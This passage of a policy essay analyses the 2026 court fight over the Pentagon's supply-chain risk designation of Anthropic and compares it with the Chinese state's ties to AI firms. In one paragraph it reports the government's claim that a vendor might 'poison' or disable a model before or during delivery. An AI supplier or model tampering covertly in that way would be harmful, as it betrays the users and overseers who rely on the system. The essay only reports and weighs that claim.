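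| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and contractors supplying it | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. In that order, Lin (2026) stressed that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. In August she entered final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

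Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove this, the company had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The Pentagon's whole written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

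The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin thought it had not proved this, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone treating them as a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the newspapers, and he carried out the threat the day after Amodei's public refusal.

She also found that the government should have warned Anthropic and let it respond. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, too late to correct a basic mistake in it. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. In fact, the company cannot access a model once it is running on military systems. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before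 using it.

The government later stopped relying on that danger and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude before delivering it. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other lab's model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

Lin thought the 2010 law did not apply even if the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic. She read it as covering secret acts such as hacking, but Anthropic had announced in advance which uses it objected to, something a saboteur would have little reason to do.

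The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He told six congressional committees that none was available but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract.

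That last fault matters most for regulatory independence, because the official who wanted a concession from Anthropic also judged whether the company was dangerous after it refused. Even an honest official in that position might come to see a stubborn negotiator as a threat. An intelligence official with no part in the talks could still have recommended exclusion, but the recommendation would have been more credible.

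Anthropic lost one of its constitutional arguments, that Trump had no power at all to order agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not proved this. She found the order unlawful because of its motive and the lack of warning, so a president who disliked Claude for ordinary reasons might still be able to tell agencies to stop using it.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

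### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit case went to Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. In April they declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. They compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes this reasoning.

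At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson, however, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "just a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

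The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under either the 2018 law or the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

The different statutes explain part of the disagreement with the California court. A judge can find that Anthropic is not an "adversary" and still accept that "any person" includes it. But both laws address sabotage and malicious tampering, so the wider phrase alone does not make a dispute over contract terms a security risk.

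The judges also seem to have differed on what the government was reacting to. Lin thought it was reacting mainly to Anthropic's public statements. The appeals judges, in the April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), described the company's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision. A customer can normally act on a supplier's refusal, even if it may not punish the supplier for criticism.

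The majority and Lin also disagreed about urgency. The majority upheld the immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*. Lin had found no urgency that would excuse the lack of warning. There were good reasons to doubt the urgency, because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for months and Michael was still trying to sign a contract.

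Rao's remark about the black box is true, but it also applies to the models the Pentagon was replacing Claude with. Nobody can fully explain why any frontier model gives the answers it does. If being a black box makes a model a security risk, the Pentagon should have been as worried about the replacements.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Kevin Frazier (2026) supported Anthropic's criticism of how the panel had read the law in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He argued that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, while Congress's own statements indicate that it had other threats in mind.

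The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept, because the ruling gives agency heads a way to exclude domestic suppliers after an open disagreement. In its California case, Anthropic said the principles at stake would affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

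Two days after the government's filing, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided on the request, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law remained in force.

### How far a supplier may limit the military

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military cannot plan around a tool if its supplier may object to how it is used. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Even if Anthropic always said yes, a commander facing an incoming attack could not wait for an answer.

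Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show what the executive objected to, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. But an officer who heard the story might reasonably wonder how Anthropic would respond to the next operation.

Another argument, based on democracy, is that voters can remove a government but not a company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon that is listed on the D.C. Circuit's docket. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

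All this is a strong reason to buy from another supplier. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch, and its two limits had not stopped any operation that the record describes. But it would be odd to read a law about tampering as covering a supplier that says openly what it will not sell. Congress acted in 2010 because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code. In its instructions two years later, the Pentagon described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

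The Pentagon does have one reasonable argument, which is that it was using Claude largely through other companies' products, so ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed the model from its systems. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already have ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memo did not mention the problem. Still, a military that has decided it cannot rely on a model needs some way to keep it out of the systems it buys.

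The two limits raise questions that the case could not settle. Amodei may be right that current law permits kinds of AI surveillance that most Americans would reject. If so, a contract with one company offers little protection, because the government can use another company's model. He was also asking the military to trust his engineers' judgment about what Claude could safely do. They probably knew more than the Pentagon about Claude's reliability, but they had no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

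### Buying, excluding and regulating

The case turned on the difference between three powers that the government holds over a lab.

The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but it has some duties that a private customer does not. The Supreme Court has held that it may not simply drop a contractor for speaking on a matter of public concern. Judges must weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's need to get its work done. At a hearing in California, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

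The government can also exclude a supplier from other companies' contracts. This makes sense when one bad component could compromise a whole system. A weapons maker, for example, should not be allowed to install a chip that the Pentagon knows an enemy has altered. But exclusion also puts pressure on companies that are not involved in the dispute. They may have to rebuild their products, and they have a strong incentive to drop the supplier before they are required to.

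Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic went further by covering business unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers conceded that he lacked the authority to impose it, but nobody withdrew the post announcing it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by giving no more work to companies that ignored it.

Regulation works through general rules. Congress could require every supplier of military AI to accept all lawful uses, or it could forbid everyone from using AI to attack people without a human decision. Either rule would apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI as much as to Anthropic, and the companies would know about it before they signed a contract. Legislators would have to defend the rule in public, and voters could remove them from office over it.

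The Pentagon set its standard through contracts and then made an example of Anthropic for refusing it, which achieved much of the effect of a general rule without the Pentagon having to write or explain one. Lin held that making a public example is a way of regulating because it changes how everyone else behaves, so the courts should not treat the measures as an ordinary customer's decision. This seems right, and it explains why the Pentagon's good argument for changing suppliers does not justify the measures it took.

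Anthropic's estimates suggest that exclusion would cost it far more than losing its Pentagon contract. The company told the California court that, if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon contract could have paid at most about $100 million a year, so even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times as much.

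These figures are Anthropic's claims in support of its lawsuit. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then the California court had suspended most of the measures. The measures did have immediate effects. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

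### Independence from industry, or coercion of it?

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic counts against the simplest fear about patronage, that the government will never hurt a lab whose product it needs. The Pentagon gave up a model it relied on heavily during a military conflict. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers, including everything on the Maven platform, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

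The move took longer than planned. In March the Pentagon had told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He is not a neutral judge of his own decision, but no evidence has emerged that the switch caused a serious military failure. This suggests that a determined buyer can replace a frontier lab in little more than six months.

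The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other labs were ready to take the work. OpenAI signed an agreement for "all lawful purposes" on the day of Trump's order, though it says it kept some safeguards. By May, eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use". The Pentagon therefore remained as dependent as before on frontier labs as a group.

The Pentagon was also trying to loosen restrictions on its own use of Claude, not to protect the public from Anthropic. It punished the company for keeping two restrictions that were meant to protect people from the government. A regulator that penalises a lab for hiding a dangerous fault may use some of the same legal tools, but it does so to protect the public from the lab. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether officials would act against a lab they favoured if it endangered people outside the government.

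Coercion is therefore a better description of the episode than regulatory independence. Hegseth could have ended the contract in February and chosen another supplier, and Anthropic would have had little to complain about. Instead, he threatened Anthropic's other business too, which made it riskier for every lab to disagree with the Pentagon.

This could make future regulation harder. Officials learn much of what they know about AI risks from people inside the labs. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill" professional debate about how the technology could go wrong. An engineer at another lab might now think twice before publishing a finding that embarrasses the Pentagon, or a manager might ask for a softer version. (A group of OpenAI and Google employees also backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although their employers stood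 to gain its business.)

The coercion had limits. Anthropic never gave up its two restrictions, and it won in one court. The government also still wanted its products. In April the company briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model, and Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos while the department was telling the courts that it could not trust Anthropic as a supplier.

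## How the Chinese state is tied to its AI firms

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued the government. A Chinese AI company would struggle to do either, and American officials have often talked as if such companies and the Chinese state were a single organisation. The full version of that claim is state–firm fusion, in which the ruling authority can direct a nominally private firm from inside and the firm has no effective way to refuse.

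A firm can meet one half of this definition without the other. A founder who holds nearly all the votes in his company may be the only insider who can direct it, but he may still have to obey any order from outside.

Most of China's leading AI developers are private. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology firms, helped by state support. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba built its Qwen models with money from online shopping and cloud computing, and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, now trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The Communist Party and the government can influence such companies through six main channels:

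| Channel | What the state gains | Does it work from inside the firm? | Room to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party committees | Information, and a way to pass on policy | Yes | A firm must allow one, but often supplies its leader |
| Special shareholdings | A director, or a say over certain decisions | Yes | Little, if the firm depends on state licences |
| State investment funds | Shares, sometimes with votes | Partly | Considerable, if the firm has other money |
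| Intelligence law | Help from any company or citizen | No | Almost none in law |
| Military-civil fusion | Civilian technology for the armed forces | Mostly not | A firm can usually choose not to bid |
| Registration of AI services | A check on models before the public uses them | No | Only by staying out of the public market |

### Party committees and special shares

Chinese company law requires firms to let Party members form a Party organisation and to give it what it needs to operate. The Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work. By the Party's count, about 73% of private companies had one in 2017. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, the Party organisation's formal role is smaller and consists mainly of promoting Party policy, checking that the firm obeys the law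 and leading the staff union.

A private company's Party secretary is often one of its own executives, so its Party committee can pass the company's views to officials as well as relay their instructions to the company. There is little public evidence that these committees decide what AI developers train or release.

Special management shares are China's version of the golden share. A state body takes about 1% of a subsidiary and receives a board seat or a veto over some decisions. An entity linked to the internet regulator took such a stake in a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021, and another took one in an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. Both subsidiaries dealt with media and online content, so the stakes are much stronger evidence of state control over what people read and watch than of state control over Alibaba's language models.

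The nearest equivalent at a leading AI developer is DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in June 2026, which brought in about $7.4 billion. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, ordinary investors had to invest through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, got no votes, and cannot sell for five years. Only a state-backed AI fund invested in DeepSeek directly and got votes. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not independently verify these terms.

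The state's investment in DeepSeek probably did not give it direct influence over the company's future models, licensing and foreign deals, although *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, in the newsletter ciw.news, concluded that it did. By the newsletter's own figures, the state fund contributed roughly 1 billion yuan to a company worth at least $52 billion, which would buy about 0.3% of it, while Liang controls roughly 84%. Unless the fund has special rights that nobody has disclosed, it cannot outvote him. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to the newsletter's about the same deal.

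Liang got Tencent, one of China's richest companies, to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, but he did not, or perhaps could not, impose those terms on the state fund.

### State money

Foreign investors once funded much of China's technology industry, but tension with the United States drove many of them away, and state funds took over much of their role. The foreign share of Chinese venture deals, by value, fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. State-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data reported in *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). Since April 2026, strategically important AI companies have also reportedly needed approval to accept American investment.

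The change goes well beyond AI. State-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79% a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Beijing's Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China's Innovation Landscape* (2026). A founder who needs a large sum will now probably deal with some part of the state.

But "the state" here means many investors with different aims. In March 2025 Zhipu took money from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. A city that invests in a start-up usually wants offices, jobs and tax revenue, and it competes with other cities for them. This competition gives the start-up some bargaining power and makes state money less effective as a means of control, although a company that depends on several governments has reason not to annoy any of them.

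### The duty to help intelligence agencies

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Intelligence officers may ask companies for help. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to hand over data that the police or state security need for an investigation.

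Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 can compel by itself. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, and it does not plainly authorise every demand. In practice, the wording may matter less than who interprets it. A company that thought a demand unlawful could object only to the security services or to courts that answer to the Party, and could not do so publicly. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how often agencies make such demands of AI firms.

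The user data that Chinese authorities could obtain from DeepSeek depends on how people use its models. DeepSeek stores conversations from its own app on servers in China. Someone who downloads one of its openly available models and runs it on their own computer sends the company no data.

### Permission to release a model

China has required companies to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, since August 2023. The duty covers services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which includes any general chatbot. It works roughly as follows:

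1. The company checks its training data and tests the model's answers.
2. It submits the results to the provincial office of the regulator, which can test the model itself.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the national regulator.
4. Once the service is on the register, the company can open it to the public and must display its registration details.

Zhipu was in the first group to get through, in August 2023. By the end of March 2025 the national register held 346 services.

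A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. The company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, many of them political, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second test stops developers from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether.

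Registration is ordinary regulation in that the regulator is separate from the company. But it shapes the product to an unusual degree, because developers have to train their models to give acceptable answers. Companies can avoid the process only by limiting a model to research or internal use, or by not offering it to the mainland public.

### Keeping models and people in the country

In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed limits on exporting 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the limits would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive data and containing at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's ten best on measures such as performance. Open-source releases would get automatic licences. According to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in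 Global Times, a state newspaper, the ministry justified the limits by saying that terrorists or criminals might use such technology to attack critical systems.

The proposal was open for comment for a month, but companies had to start registering exports immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision of the export list that had begun this way, and suggested that the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The burden looks light so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), and foreigners can still use Chinese models through websites and apps without a licence.

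In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. State companies have long kept their executives' passports, but such limits are unusual at private firms. Officials decide whom to restrict by how important they consider the person's work, regardless of rank.

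*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that by late September some executives' spouses and children needed approval too, even for a short holiday. Rules in force since 15 September let the authorities stop people from leaving China if they might endanger its industrial or technological security. All the reports of individual restrictions rest on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how many people the restrictions affect.

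These travel limits are among the state's most coercive tools, and it can use them without having any role inside the company. An executive whose family needs permission to visit relatives in Singapore has a strong personal reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's national policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and personnel. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy, though officials now use the term less often in public.

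Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the American defence think tank CNAS, that China had not yet fused its military and civilian sectors, despite the strategy's name. In a shorter version for CNAS (2021), they accepted that concerns about the strategy are legitimate, since Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive foreign technology and secretly passed it to the military. But they thought that American officials often misdescribed the policy. When the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok, it called the app an "active" participant in military-civil fusion but could offer hardly any evidence of harm to national security.

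China needs a policy of military-civil fusion partly because its defence industry was closed to outsiders and dominated by state-owned conglomerates for decades. Private firms have since become significant suppliers to the military, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US*, but they still face bureaucracy and corruption. Even so, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that the policy was a consequential part of China's plan to overtake the United States.

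The best public data on who supplies AI to the Chinese military come from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2023 and 2024 to 1,560 winners. It looks closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts, sorting them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership.

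Nearly three-quarters of the 338 vendors were nontraditional, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts in total, more than either of the other groups. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were old suppliers, either state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

The notices exclude classified purchases, and those that gave a price totaled only $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The ownership labels rely on companies' descriptions of themselves, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the "nontraditional" firms have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They also could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the pattern.

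Still, 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts, well over twice the number that won one. Companies evidently want the work, which can bring subsidies, prestige and access to more profitable contracts that the military does not advertise. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a later study of the military's requests for bids, suggests that the requests were so explicit about sensitive needs probably because the military wanted to attract commercial suppliers. The military would have less need to advertise if it could simply order private companies to help.

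The Chinese state may not need the developers' help. DeepSeek publishes its models openly, and a private contractor called 100 Trust has won some of the military's largest contracts to build them into military systems. DeepSeek would have no practical way to stop this even if it objected.

### Strict regulation without an independent regulator

Close ties to the Party have not protected China's technology companies from punishment. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder and a Party member, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted a share sale at his other company, Ant Group. The sale was due to raise more than $34 billion and would have been the world's largest. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its platform. The internet regulator began investigating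 the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares started trading in New York, and in 2022 fined it about 8 billion yuan.

Alibaba's treatment of merchants was abusive, and other countries might well have punished it, but it had gone on for years before the regulator acted. In her book *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains why Chinese regulation swings between leniency and crackdown. While the leadership favours an industry, regulators have little reason to confront its biggest companies. Once top leaders signal displeasure, agencies compete to show their loyalty and often go too far. Investors then panic, growth suffers, and the leadership tells the agencies to ease off.

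The state's approach shifted again in February 2025, when Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and DeepSeek's Liang. Zhang argues that Chinese AI regulation is more lenient in practice than on paper because the leadership wants the industry to grow. On her account, both the leniency and the strictness follow signals from the leadership rather than the decisions of an independent regulator. The internet regulator is also an office of the Party.

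The government is nevertheless willing to place burdens on AI companies to protect their users. In December 2025 it published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, which would require companies, among other things, to remind people to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human when a user talked about suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Two of the country's largest developers chose to withdraw features before then, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

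A more severe case followed in September, when Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of misusing its Claude models. It alleged that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had secretly sent their customers' requests to Claude, so that people who thought they were using a Chinese model were using an American one. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* gives figures of more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks. Some of the exchanges reportedly contained police records.

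The internet regulator summoned all seven companies, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, sending officials to their offices to question senior staff (The Standard, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*). The regulator was worried that military, police and corporate secrets had reached the United States. Alibaba was not a focus, though Anthropic had accused it of a larger campaign (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). This suggests that the regulator cared much more about leaks of Chinese data than about whether Chinese companies had copied an American model.

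The episode is also evidence against the idea that the state controls DeepSeek from inside. A state fund had held voting rights in DeepSeek since June, and DeepSeek was allegedly sending police data to an American company in July, yet the regulator seems to have learned of it from Anthropic, an American competitor. The fund may not have shared what it knew, or may have been too new to know anything. But if the state were directing DeepSeek's work, it should already have known where the data were going.

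### Do these ties amount to fusion?

Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argued in *Beyond Ownership* that the ownership of a large Chinese company matters less than its closeness to state power. In their view, the state has less control over state-owned companies than its shares suggest, and more over private ones. Successful firms of both kinds come to look alike, because they dominate their markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and carry out state policy. In a talk summarised by Borkson, Milhaupt added that state companies sometimes refuse to carry out government policies, most notably in real estate.

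They call this "capture of the state", in which companies actively seek officials' favour. In *Party-state capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai give the Party the more active role. They argue that it now puts its political survival before economic development and increasingly uses its power to discipline private businesses. In *China's Political Economy and International Backlash* (2022), they describe how the blurring of state and private interests has also led foreign governments to treat ordinary Chinese companies as security threats.

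DeepSeek's history partly fits the older theory, since the company received state investment only after it became famous. But the theory doesn't easily explain the limits on executives' holidays, which few companies would lobby for. Party-state capitalism explains the events of 2026 better, which is unsurprising because Milhaupt and Zheng set out the older theory five years before the action against Ant and Alibaba.

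Neither theory requires full fusion. The second half of the definition describes China fairly well, because a company that receives a firm order from the top leadership cannot realistically refuse it. The first half fits the private AI developers less well. Their founders choose the research, hire the staff and compete fiercely with each other, and most of the state's strongest powers over them operate from outside the company. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which seems more accurate than "fusion". Golden shares and Party committees could give the state more control from inside if it chose to use them that way.

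### What a company can do when it disagrees

Chinese companies have the most influence before a policy is final. An April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have made developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data and their models' answers, a standard no developer could have met. After companies and academics objected, the final version required developers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted research and internal use. The proposed export controls have gone through a similar round of comments.

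Companies can also take advantage of divisions within the state. The Commerce Ministry wants exports, the internet regulator wants control of information, and cities want investment, so a company can look for an ally among them. Officials who need a company's expertise may wait while it works out how to comply. A founder with enough money can turn down investors, as Liang did for years, or keep control when he accepts them.

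Resisting in public is far riskier, as Ma's case showed. Alibaba accepted its fine without going to court. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, but a lawsuit challenging the leadership on national security would have almost no chance of success and might bring further trouble.

A company may also have to put national goals ahead of its own. ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that Trump said Beijing had refused to let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted China to develop its own chips. If he is right, developers short of computing power had to do without chips that would have helped them.

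Moving abroad does not reliably free an AI company from Beijing's control either. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that the two companies undo the deal, and reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while it investigated. Engineers with international ambitions may now decide to go abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to keep in the country.

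## Is the American relationship comparable to the Chinese one?

Chinese AI companies mostly run their own research, but none of them could openly defy a firm order from the top leadership. Few people who compare American labs with them claim that Washington runs OpenAI. A more plausible version of the comparison concerns the regulators, and has five steps:

1. The federal government gives frontier labs benefits they value, and it relies on their products.
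2. The president, who wants the labs to succeed, also directs most of the federal bodies that could regulate them.
3. This makes those bodies less willing to act against the labs.
4. Something similar makes Chinese regulators less willing to act against Chinese AI companies.
5. Closeness therefore weakens regulatory independence in a comparable way in both countries.

"Comparable" could mean that the same thing is happening in both countries, or that it has gone equally far in both. People who disagree about the comparison often use the word in different senses.

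### Who makes the comparison and who rejects it

In *The U.S. Marches Toward State Capitalism With American Characteristics*, Ip (2025) wrote that Trump was imitating the Chinese Communist Party by extending political control ever deeper into the economy. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said the administration was using the state to "reward allies, punish enemies, and exact tribute".

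The comparison became more specific to AI when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. In Vox's *The one question everyone should be asking after OpenAI's deal* (2026), a journalist who had spent years covering China's surveillance of Uyghurs wrote that the threats reminded her of China's policy of military-civil fusion. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, told her that they "copy the worst aspects" of that policy. He thinks forcing companies to serve the military gets it some technology quickly but destroys the trust it needs for a long partnership.

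Others think American capitalism has changed without becoming like China's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America* (2025) describes a distinctly American form, in which the government invests in chosen firms, brokers their deals and charges them for access to markets. Lincicome (2026), in *American Free Enterprise Is Under Attack*, prefers the term "state corporatism".

Zhang (2026) argues in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that the two countries are not converging. American politicians mostly discuss government stakes in AI labs as a way to share the technology's wealth with citizens. China's national AI fund, in her view, invests so that companies' products work well together. If DeepSeek's models run well on Huawei's chips, for example, developers who use them have a reason to buy Chinese hardware.

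Rapley (2025) thinks that in the United States the richest players capture the state and use it to limit competition. This is a real objection to the view that Washington gives the orders. But it makes the two countries less different than it seems to, since Milhaupt and Zheng found that large Chinese firms also cultivate officials for their own benefit.

Chinese commentators make the comparison too. China Daily, a state newspaper, described the Army's commissioning of four technology executives as a "symbolic merger" of commercial and military roles. Other state-affiliated commentary took the Anthropic dispute as a sign of structural instability in American AI, according to the University of Oxford (2026). Both descriptions suit Beijing, but it is hard to see how the American state could have merged with its labs and also be fighting one of them in court.

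Much of the American writing is about government shareholdings, which makes it less relevant to the labs, because a government stake in a frontier lab is still only a proposal. By October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later), mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing and worth around $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Dalibor Rohac of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* that a government that owns a tenth of a company it regulates is "not a neutral umpire". The government's stake in Intel fits that description.

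If the proposal goes ahead, the objection will apply to the labs as well. Michael Bloomberg has already raised it, according to *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan* (2026). Zhang adds that the government might come to see the labs as too big to fail. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests small non-voting stakes, with the returns going to a separate public fund. This would keep officials out of the boardroom but leave the conflict of interest in place.

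### What the labs gain, and who directs their regulators

The claim that each side needs the other is mostly right, although federal purchases are a small part of what the labs gain. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists what the labs want from the government, including chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets. Presidential backing also helps. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, their $500 billion data-centre venture, at the White House and publicly credited Trump.

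A government can withhold that kind of help without breaking a contract. A delayed power connection might matter a great deal to a lab that would barely notice losing a Pentagon award. The government relies more on the labs as a group than on any one of them.

Trump also has real control over federal regulators. The Commerce Department, which tests models and licenses exports, answers to him. He dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members, and its remaining leadership has joined his task force on AI. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration has been reclassifying thousands of career civil servants so that it can fire them at will. That would make it riskier for an agency lawyer to press a case the administration doesn't want.

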